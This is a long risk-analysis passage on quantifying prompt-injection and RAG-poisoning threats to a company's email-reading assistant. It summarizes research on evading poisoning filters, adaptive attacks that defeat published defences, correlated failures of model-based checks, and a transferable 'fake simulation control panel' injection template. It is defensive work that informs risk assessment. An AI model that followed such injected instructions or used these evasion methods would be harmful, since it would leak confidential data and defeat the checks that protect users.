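Many defences score each retrieved document for signs of poisoning and block those that score above a threshold. Researchers often judge such a filter by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for one that scores documents at random.

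A filter can have a high AUROC and still block nothing. Suppose it scores poisoned documents at about 0.99 and clean ones at about 0.01, and blocks everything above 0.5. If attackers write their documents differently and the poisoned documents' scores fall to 0.2, the filter still ranks them above clean ones but lets them all through.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) produced this failure in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. In their medical corpus, the poisoned documents were much shorter than the clean ones, and a filter they had trained caught them all. They then padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with shuffled words. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its own threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. A new threshold, set to block 5% of clean documents, would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. The first stage of TrustRAG went from missing none of the poisoned documents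 to missing 82.7%.

They also tested RAGuard, a published filter, on the original PoisonedRAG passages. When they deleted the copied question from the start of each passage, RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and the system still retrieved 93% of the passages. RAGuard's AUROC fell to 0.758, so a new threshold would have helped little. These results did not require redesigning the attack against a particular filter.

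These results cast doubt on many published defences. Of 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least 8 used poisoned documents that contained a copy of the question, which makes them easier to detect. Twelve did not report the false-positive rate, the share of clean documents blocked, at the threshold intended for practical use. Without that rate, a low miss rate may mean only that the filter blocks many documents. In one test with TrustRAG's released code, the filter left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions.

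If the company bought a filter with a reported miss rate of 2%, the analyst might cut row C's susceptibility from 0.30 to 0.006 and its expected loss to $600. If the filter instead missed 98.6%, as the one in the medical test did, the expected loss would be $29,580, almost the same as without the filter. If suppliers upload 1,000 genuine files a year, a filter that blocks 5% of clean documents would also hold back 50 genuine files while screening for two false notices.

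### Injection rates by number of attempts

Some of the most useful figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat notes that the report separates results by the setting in which the model works, unlike other developers' reports. Several of the tests use attacks from the security company Gray Swan.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
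| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
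| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates of up to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The Opus 4.6 figures are from an earlier VentureBeat article. The two Gray Swan results after 15 attempts are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says that another of its models, Mythos 5, had the lowest attack success rate recorded until then on a Gray Swan benchmark.

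Newer models clearly resist these attacks better, but the table still doesn't give a single injection rate to copy into row B. The figures for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%. The company's assistant reads email and writes answers with links, so it matches neither the coding setting nor the graphical interface setting.

The attackers in the tests may also differ from those the company faces. Gray Swan ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). People who enter such a competition are probably better at injection than most criminals who email a mid-sized company, so the rates could overstate row B's susceptibility.

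If the analyst's other estimates don't change, row B ranks above row A as long as more than about 1% of malicious emails succeed. At the single-attempt rates of 2.09% to 17.8%, row B would still rank first, with expected losses of about $100,000 to $854,000.

The zero for Opus 5, the best result in the published figures, is harder to use as a probability because it leaves the ranking uncertain. If the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of malicious emails, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 1/131, or 0.8%. Row B's expected loss would then be about $37,000, between those of rows A and C. But zero successes in 129 tests are also compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, which would raise the expected loss to $110,000 and put row B first.

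### One attack or twenty attempts

The success rates by number of attempts show why units matter. An attacker with one goal may make many attempts, which security staff together call a campaign. Frequency and susceptibility can be recorded in the register per attempt or per campaign, but both have to use the same unit.

Suppose each of row A's 50 attacks a year is an employee's attempt to see a restricted file, and the row's susceptibility of 0.10 is the success rate of a single message in a test. An employee who fails can rephrase the request and try again. If each employee tries 20 times and the tries are independent, an employee's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. Row A's expected loss is then 50 × 0.88 × $10,000, or about $439,000, well above row B's $240,000. Seven tries per employee would be enough to rank row A above row B.

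The error can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the 50 are single messages from the chat log, sent by two or three employees who each try 20 times. If the company counts one loss per successful employee, however many files that person sees, it should expect only 2.2 losses a year.

| What the 50 counts | Losses a year | Expected annual loss | Row A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who try once each | 5 | $50,000 | Second |
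| Employees who try 20 times each | 44 | $439,000 | First |
| Messages, 20 from each employee | 2.2 | $22,000 | Third |

The first two rows of the table have the same attacker count and test result, so a reader could not tell from the register that they describe different situations.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the effect of trying again. With a 4.7% chance per attempt, independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed 38% of the time within 10 tries and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, because attempts on the same target are correlated. The number of tries still matters when the analyst uses measured rates. If row A's employees succeeded as often as Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 4.5, the row's expected loss would be $23,500 with one try each, $168,000 with 10 and $315,000 with 100. Row A would again move from third place to first.

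The sender of a malicious email (row B) can't adjust each attempt the way an employee at the chat box can, because the sender doesn't see the model's refusals. When an email fails, the sender doesn't know whether the spam filter stopped it, no question retrieved it, or the model ignored the instruction. Sending 20 more emails is easy, but the sender learns little from each failure, and every extra email gives the company another chance to notice the attack. A success rate from a test where the attacker sees the model's replies would therefore be too high for this sender.

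The exception is when the company uses a widely sold assistant. A criminal could buy the same product, practise on it and send only the version that works. The mail log would show a single attack, but the analyst would need the success rate after 100 or 200 attempts.

The company can avoid some of this by choosing which unit to count before it runs its own tests. For row A, the chat logs identify the user, so it can count employees who try to get a restricted file and give each tester as many attempts as those employees usually make. For row B, it can count emails and have testers send each one without seeing what the assistant does with it. It should also run a second test in which the testers practise first, since nobody knows whether the company will face senders who have practised.

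## Threats that are not independent

Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, in which case P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y). If a criminal practises on a widely sold assistant and finds an email that works, a second email built the same way will probably work too, so the two attacks are not independent.

An analyst can wrongly assume independence by listing one attack in two rows, treating losses with a shared cause as unrelated, or multiplying a susceptibility by a cost when the two rise together. These mistakes distort different parts of the register, so they need different corrections.

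### One email in two rows

Suppose the company's analyst had named the rows after types of attack, with one row for corpus poisoning and another for indirect prompt injection. Row B's emails fit both, so each row would get 12 attacks a year and an expected loss of $240,000. The register's total would rise from $320,000 to $560,000, although the company would receive the same emails.

The probabilities would be wrong too. With 12 attacks and a susceptibility of 0.05, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 46%. Treating the two rows as independent would give a 71% chance of a leak in at least one of them, but they describe the same leaks, so the chance is still 46%.

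Dividing the 12 emails between the two rows would correct the total, but each row would then show only $120,000. A company that funded controls for rows above $150,000 would fund neither.

Attack stages can cause the same confusion. NVIDIA divides an attack into reconnaissance, poisoning, hijacking, persistence and impact, and lists indirect injection as a technique within the poisoning stage. A single forum post with hidden instructions can go through all five stages, so a register with one row per stage would count it five times. The stages are still useful for writing a row, because the poisoning stage identifies the route and the impact stage the outcome.

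The Open Group defines a loss scenario as a "story of loss that forms a sentence". For row B, the sentence could be "An outsider's email enters the corpus, and confidential data leaves through a link." It names one route and one outcome, so a leak caused by an email belongs only in that row. The payload can stay in its own column, since it affects which controls will work.

Sorting the company's rows this way also shows what is missing:

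| Route | Data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | The company pays a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Row A | None, since users would mislead only themselves |
| Inbound email | Row B | Missing: an email that gives a false bank account |
| Supplier upload | Missing: a supplier file with hidden instructions | Row C |

Some attacks have two outcomes. If one email leaks a contract and redirects a payment, the analyst can record it under the more expensive outcome and add the other cost to that row's loss magnitude. A different rule would also work, as long as it puts each attack in only one row.

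### One bypass behind many leaks

Separate attacks can still share a cause. The same filter and model handle all 12 of Row B's emails. If each email independently has a 0.05 chance of success, the probability of five or more leaks in a year is about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a bypass exists, meaning a way of writing the email that gets past both the filter and the model. If it exists, each of the 12 emails has a 0.5 probability of succeeding; otherwise none succeed. The expected number of leaks is still 0.1 × 12 × 0.5 = 0.6, but the probability of five or more is about 8%, more than 400 times higher than if the emails succeeded independently.

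The chance of any leak falls from 46% to 10%, which makes the company's own record misleading. If each year has an independent 10% chance of a bypass, the company has a 73% chance of three years in a row without a leak, compared with 16% under the original estimate. After three such years, it might well conclude that row B was overrated. But the first leak would be a strong warning, because it would raise the next email's chance of success from 5% to 50%.

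The expected annual loss doesn't change. One year in ten has an average of six leaks, costing $2.4 million, and the other nine have none, so the average is $240,000 a year. Since averages add even when events are related, a ranking by expected loss is still valid when threats share a cause, provided each row's average is right.

A ranking by the chance of a very bad year may change if the emails in row B are not independent. The FAIR Institute's sample leak of $5 million has almost the same expected loss as row B, and its chance of costing at least $2 million in a year is 5%. For row B, that chance is 0.02% if the emails are independent and 8% if they depend on a bypass. A finance director insuring against very bad years would therefore rank row B below the leak in the first case and above it in the second.

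A bypass can also connect rows A and B, because both depend on the model following an instruction it should have ignored. Suppose the same bypass raised row A's susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.55 in the years it occurred, leaving the average at 0.10. In a year with the bypass, rows A and B together would cost about $2.7 million, compared with $25,000 in other years. The chance that the whole register costs more than $1 million in a year would rise from the 2% calculated earlier to about 10%. The bypass wouldn't affect row C, since the supplier's notice contains no instruction.

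### What a second filter is worth

Shared causes also reduce the value of layering controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is based on multiplying miss rates, so two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if they failed independently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters whose failures are correlated. If they miss attacks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same attack is

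*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

To apply this to row B, suppose that half of the malicious emails would succeed without a filter, and that the company's present filter misses 10% of them. That gives the original susceptibility of 0.05. The company is considering a second filter that also misses 10%:

| Correlation between the filters' misses | Both miss | Row B's expected loss with both | Yearly value of the second filter |
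|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $24,000 | $216,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | $132,000 | $108,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $240,000 | $0 |

At $150,000 a year, the second filter would be worth buying only if its misses had little correlation with the first filter's.

A correlation near 0.5 is realistic for two filters that are both language models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two model-based checks on AI agents' actions. Each check missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed 5.2%, where independence predicts 1.1%. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.43, even though nobody had designed the actions to fool both models. A fixed set of rules paired with one model came close to independence.

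Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

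One pair of models, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A company using both as a precaution would have gained almost nothing on these questions. The 60% can't go into the formula as a correlation, because it comes from exam mistakes rather than injection failures, but it is a good reason to test two filters together before paying for both.

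For row B, removing links to outside addresses is probably a better second layer than another model, because the software can delete the links even if the model fails to detect the attack.

Even when controls don't share a weakness, their savings can't be added together. Removing links would save $192,000 a year if it cut row B's susceptibility to 0.01, and limiting searches to the user's own files would save $162,000 if it cut the mean loss to $130,000. Those savings total $354,000, more than the expected annual loss of $240,000. With both controls, the expected loss would be 12 × 0.01 × $130,000 = $15,600, so together they would save $224,400, and whichever control the company added second would save much less than it would alone.

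### Attacks that transfer between models

After a leak, the company might switch to another supplier's model. Whether this helps depends on how often attacks that work on one model transfer to another.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from Gray Swan's competition on all 13 models in the competition and two others. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on one of the weakest, Qwen3 VL 235B, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, although they often did on other weak models.

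The high transfer rates come from only 44 attacks, because few had beaten Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues say entrants may have inflated transfer by seeing what worked on one model and adapting it for another. But attacks didn't always succeed again even on the model they had originally beaten, so rates of 44% to 81% on a different model are still high.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for AI agents that browse the web. Injections that worked against GPT-5 also worked against the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked against weaker models failed against the strongest. A company with a resistant model is therefore fairly safe from attacks that criminals develop on weak models, but a company with a weak model is exposed to attacks developed on either.

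The bypass in row B could well be a reusable template. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks from one entrant worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They told the model it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. If 12 criminals bought the same template, their emails would look like 12 separate attacks in the company's log, but all of them would depend on whether that one trick worked on the model.

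Poisoned documents also transfer between models and retrievers. *RefineRAG* (2026) reports success rates of 81% to 92% on six language models, and up to 70% with retrievers the researchers hadn't optimised the documents for. In the tests that *Semantic Chameleon* reports, 7 of 15 attacks beat the most resistant model and 14 beat the least resistant one. Changing models would have stopped some of these attacks, but at least 6 of the 7 that beat the most resistant model must also have beaten the least resistant one.

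### When many companies lose at once

Insurers have studied correlated cyber losses for much longer, because one cause can produce claims from thousands of customers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* summarises a 2006 paper in which Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria distinguished correlation between systems inside a firm from correlation between firms. Insider attacks are highly correlated within a firm but only weakly across firms. Worms can spread within and between firms, and Mydoom infected an estimated one million computers within five days.

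Row A is an insider attack, so an insurer can infer little about other companies from a dishonest employee at this one. Row B is closer to the worm, since a template that works on a popular assistant could work against every company that uses that assistant.

Böhme and Kataria estimated correlations from attacks on networks of decoy computers, but their estimates were rough, and data on rare shared failures are still scarce. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites their finding that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated. Its own model of cloud outages uses assumed correlations between providers because there were too few past outages to estimate them.

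The insurance industry has recently applied the same concern to AI. The insurance broker Aon has warned of systemic losses from failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can be correlated even among companies with different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*), because their systems can share unnoticed weaknesses (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). The transfer experiments support this, at least for injection.

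*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this danger accumulation risk and judges it low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expects it to grow as companies come to rely on a few model providers. An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the customer with the loss. If the company plans to insure against row B, it should check whether the policy covers a failure that hits many customers at once, since that may be when it needs to claim.

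### Susceptibility and cost that rise together

Risk factors within a single row can also depend on each other, although Open FAIR assumes they are independent. An earlier example showed the effect of attack frequency and susceptibility rising in the same years. Susceptibility and loss magnitude can also rise together, because attackers who prepare carefully are more likely both to succeed and to know what is worth stealing.

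Suppose half of row B's emails come from opportunists, who send the same message to thousands of companies, and half come from criminals who have chosen this company as a target:

| Attacker | Share of attacks | Susceptibility | Cost of a leak | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 50% | 0.01 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Targeted | 50% | 0.09 | $750,000 | $67,500 |
| Simple average | | 0.05 | $400,000 | $34,000 |

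The averages match the analyst's original figures for row B. Multiplying them gives 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 per attack, but the true average loss is $34,000. The $14,000 difference is the covariance of susceptibility and cost, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Over 12 attacks, the expected annual loss for row B is $408,000 rather than $240,000.

FAIR's formula is sound, but the analyst misapplied it by averaging the cost over everyone who might attack. The Open Group defines loss magnitude as the loss resulting from a loss event, so the average should cover only attacks that succeed. Targeted attacks make up half of the attempts but 90% of the leaks. The mean cost of a leak is therefore 0.9 × $750,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $680,000, and 0.05 × $680,000 gives the correct $34,000.

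An analyst can easily make this mistake by asking colleagues what a "typical" attacker would steal. Using figures from actual breaches avoids it, because they include only attacks that succeeded, but the attackers behind those breaches may differ from the ones the company faces.

Using $680,000 per leak gives the correct expected loss today but can mislead the company about how much a control saves. A filter that stops every opportunist but no targeted attacker would lower susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.045. It would save only the opportunists' share of the loss, which is 6 × $500 = $3,000 a year, but at $680,000 per leak it would appear to save about $41,000.

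Splitting the row prevents this error. Open FAIR calls a group of attackers with shared characteristics a threat community, and O-RA advises separate scenarios when causes differ greatly. The targeted emails would have an expected loss of $405,000 a year and rank first. The opportunist emails, at $3,000, would rank below rows A and C, and the company could probably ignore them. The company's log would help less, since the two kinds of email may look similar until one succeeds.

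### Bayesian networks

Defenders of FAIR can reply that analysts are free to model dependence, and that Bayesian networks are a good way to do it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. In row B, an arrow would run from "a bypass exists" to "the email succeeds", and the table for "the email succeeds" would give a probability of success of 0.5 with a bypass and 0 without one.

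Wang, Neil and Fenton, in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, rebuilt the whole of FAIR in this form. They compared their network, FAIR-BN, and The Open Group's spreadsheet tool with a simulation of a million samples. All three gave similar results for ordinary inputs, but the spreadsheet did much worse when the number of losses had a distribution with a long tail of very high values. In one test it put the 99th percentile of the total loss at about 29,700, while the network gave 43,300 and the simulation 42,900. The spreadsheet used stored results and approximations that didn't suit such inputs, so the fault is in the tool, not in FAIR's definitions.

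Wang and colleagues' extension of the model is more relevant to shared causes. It describes an asset with three weaknesses and two controls, where one control can cover several weaknesses. How well a control works depends on its design and how widely the company has deployed it. If a shared control fails, it exposes several weaknesses at once, which FAIR's single susceptibility figure can't represent. They also sketch a version with an attacker who sees the defence before acting.

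FAIR-BN's basic calculation still draws the cost of each primary loss from one fixed distribution, so the analyst would have to add the type of attacker as a variable to reproduce the $34,000. A network with separate variables for "poisoning" and "injection" would also still count row B's email twice if the analyst treated the two as separate attacks.

Its tables also need more numbers. A variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Wang and colleagues say that the probabilities can come from data, experts or both, and that large data sets aren't necessary. Their extended model uses example probabilities, which are enough to show how the method works, but the company needs numbers that describe its own assistant.

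For row B, the analyst would have to replace one guess, the susceptibility of 0.05, with at least two: how likely a bypass is and how often it works. Many pairs give the same average:

| Chance that a bypass exists | Success rate if it does | Expected leaks a year | Any leak | Five or more leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bypass | 5% for every email | 0.6 | 46% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6 | 36% | 0.2% |
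| 10% | 50% | 0.6 | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.6 | 5% | 5% |

The company can't tell from an average success rate which line is right, and a network filled in with guesses could make estimates of the worst years look more precise than they are. But leaving out the shared cause is also a guess, because it amounts to choosing the first line.

The company can test this range with an ordinary FAIR simulation, without a Bayesian network. It can decide at the start of each simulated year whether a bypass exists, then use the matching susceptibility for all of that year's emails. Wang and colleagues consider simulations harder to extend than networks, which is probably true for a model with dozens of connected controls, but row B needs only one extra step.

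The company's own tests could also narrow the range if testers sent emails based on many templates and recorded which template each email used. If successes were spread evenly across the templates, the first line would be a reasonable approximation. If nearly all came from one template, the company should plan for a year in which several criminals use that template.

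## Attack success that changes over time

The analyst's susceptibility estimate of 0.05 for row B covers a whole year, but a test of the assistant might take an afternoon. Using the test result for the year assumes stationarity, meaning that the underlying probabilities stay the same over time. The number of leaks can still vary from year to year. If 12 malicious emails arrive each year and each has an independent 0.05 chance of causing a leak, the company will have no leaks in 54% of years, one in 34% and two or more in 12%.

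The assumption fails if the 0.05 changes, for example because criminals find a wording that works or the company installs a new model. Two leaks in one year could result from such a change or just bad luck, and the company can't tell which from the count alone.

### The rope that keeps its rating

The Open Group compares security controls to a rope, whose strength rating comes from its design and construction and "does not change when the rope is put to use". A rope rated at 500 pounds per square inch keeps that rating whether it holds a 10-pound weight or a 2,000-pound one, so an engineer can test it once and rely on the figure.

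Answering questions doesn't normally alter a language model, so a malicious email that failed in January will probably fail in December if nobody has changed the system. But an attacker can learn from a failed attempt by querying the assistant, reading the answer, revising the email and trying again. The emails that arrive in December may therefore look nothing like the ones tested in January.

Because The Open Group rates a control by the percentile of attackers it can resist, the rating can fall as attackers become more skilled, even if the control stays the same. In the earlier percentile example, susceptibility was 0.43. If attackers in general improved and the control's rating fell from the 70th–90th percentile range to the 50th–70th, susceptibility would rise to 0.93.

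### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers can measure how much an attacker's adaptation matters by testing a defence twice, once against a fixed attack and once against an adaptive one. A fixed attack uses text written in advance without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker designs or revises the attack with knowledge of the defence, usually by trial and error.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

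Many of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated tools and reads text that may contain an injection. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
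| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON (second run of the model as a check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Training to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting (labels on trusted text) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded.

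MetaSecAlign's 5% attack success rate under the fixed attack is the same as the susceptibility in row B. If the company's analyst had taken the figure from that test, and the senders had refined an email against the same system until it worked 96% of the time, row B's expected annual loss would be $4.6 million instead of $240,000.

The two success rates don't measure quite the same thing. The fixed attack is one text, while the adaptive attack counts as a success if any of up to 800 tries works, and more tries raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge, yet fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded.

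A low success rate for a fixed attack may be due to the model rather than the defence. The attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so every product tested with that model would get a perfect result. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded at nontrivial rates against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack.

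Filters can also stop a model from completing ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a filter but only 39% with PIGuard.

Later studies have mostly found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, had low success rates against defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. *PIArena* (2026) reports significantly higher success rates for its adaptive attack against nearly all the defences it covers, and also reports that defences which do well on one benchmark often fail on another.

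When attackers adapt, the ranking of two defences can change along with their attack success rates. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, on the model GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better against fixed attacks, so a company relying on those results would choose it. But under adaptive attack, 57.4% of attempts succeeded against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

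An adaptive test that finds no successful attack is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) tried one on its own defence, but the attacking program never got a signal it could learn from. The paper therefore limits its claims to fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

### Better attackers against an unchanged model

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, come closest to testing the rope comparison directly, because they kept the defending model the same and changed the attacker. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes while looking for an injection that works. The table shows how often each attacking model succeeded within 150 tries, across 100 scenarios:

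| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

With 100 scenarios, differences of a few points mean little. But if a company had kept using Gemini 3.8 Flash and changed nothing, the attack success rate against it would have risen from 27% to 66% when attackers switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon. A company using Gemini 4 Argon might have concluded from the first three attackers that its susceptibility was close to zero.

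Attackers also improved by reusing strategies that had worked. Kurakin and colleagues started some runs with no known strategies and let the agents save successful ones for later scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Argon attacker then succeeded in 95% of scenarios, compared with 65% when it could not save strategies. For the weaker 3.8 Flash attacker, the rate rose from 9% to 39%. Success in later scenarios therefore depended on earlier ones, so an average over the whole test doesn't show the success rate at its start or end.

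These rates are probably too high for row B because the researchers switched off Google's separate defences and the agents' goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model might resist an instruction to leak a contract more firmly than one to record a blood pressure reading. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, an attacker using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had 25 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in six scenarios (7.5%), not far from the analyst's 5%.

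Success rates measured with attackers who see the model's answers also fit row B only if criminals can practise on the same product. They fit row A better, but dozens of failed attempts by one employee would be easy to find in the chat logs.

### Adaptive tests of poisoning defences

The adaptive tests of poisoning defences give mixed results. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer defence that screens documents when they enter the corpus, reorders retrieved passages by their estimated trustworthiness, and compares the answers of three language models. With the original PoisonedRAG documents and a corpus of 2.68 million passages, the defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

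They then revised the documents to evade the first layer, without access to the retriever. All 500 got past that layer. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence in place and 56% with no defence.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that their system did no better than having no defence. That may be slightly too harsh, because revising the documents made them less effective against an undefended system, lowering their success rate from 79% to 56%. An attacker facing no defence would use the original documents, so a fairer comparison is 79% without the defence and 62% with it. If row C's susceptibility changed in the same proportion, its expected loss would fall from $30,000 to about $23,500, rather than to the $380 implied by the fixed test.

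Kumar and Sahaym also attacked their own filter with knowledge of how it worked, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through. They don't recommend the filter as a defence.

The main counterevidence comes from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduces a filter called RAGDefender. In one test, the attacker planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different false answer, and poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by ten to one. The attack succeeded 18% of the time with the filter and 99% without it. The filter also resisted paraphrased passages and other evasion attempts better than existing defences did. But its designers chose those attacks, and an outsider with hundreds of tries might find a more effective one.

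### New models and a growing corpus

Susceptibility can also change when the target model changes, even if attackers learn nothing new. In the Gemini tests, the Argon attacker's success rate with up to 150 tries was 97% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% against Gemini 4 Argon. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of model as well as its age, since Gemini 4 Argon isn't a Flash model. The difference was smaller with up to 320 tries, when the rates were 99% and 34%.

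Replacing the model can also make attacks more successful. The Argon attacker succeeded against three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, in at least 95% of scenarios. If the company switched from Gemini 4 Argon to one of these to save money, its old test results would greatly understate the attack success rate.

In a RAG system, malicious emails stay in the corpus even if they fail at first. After three years at 12 a year, there could be 36 in the index. The old model may have ignored most of them, but any of them could succeed when the company installs a new model. A risk register that counts only this year's emails would miss leaks caused by the older ones.

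The corpus itself changes every day. Zhang and colleagues found on HotpotQA, as on Natural Questions, that poisoning works less well when the corpus holds more correct texts. The success rate of the simplest PoisonedRAG attack fell from 81% to 20%, and that of the false "update" fell from 99% to 47%. For row C, genuine invoices accumulate, so a false notice may become less convincing over time. A new supplier has no such history, so susceptibility for its payments starts high.

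Differences between corpora protect a company mainly against attackers who don't know what is in its corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* includes a preliminary case study on 156,000 documents from a network security vendor. Poisoned documents designed for another corpus never succeeded there, but the system always retrieved those adapted to the vendor's corpus, ranking them first or second. A supplier already knows what its own invoices look like, so it can easily adapt a false notice.

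### One bad month in row B

Suppose one malicious email reaches the company's corpus each month. Each email has a 0.05 chance of causing a leak in eleven months of the year and a 0.5 chance in the other month, when a bypass is public. The company should expect 11 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.05 leaks that year, costing $420,000, with nearly half of the loss coming from the month with the public bypass. If the chance stayed at 0.05 all year, the company should expect 0.6 leaks, costing $240,000.

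The analyst would estimate $240,000 from a test in an ordinary month and $2.4 million from a test using the bypass. The correct average susceptibility is 0.0875, which the company would not measure by testing in any single month.

Row B ranks first with any of these figures, but a short bypass can change the order if the starting estimate is low. At the 0.8% attack success rate estimated earlier for Claude Opus 5, row B cost $37,000 a year and ranked second. If that rate rose to 50% for one month, the annual cost would rise to about $234,000. Row B would then rank first again despite the excellent test result, assuming row A is unchanged.

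If the company stopped indexing inbound email after the first week of the bad month, it would avoid about three-quarters of that month's expected loss, or $150,000.

### Revising the register

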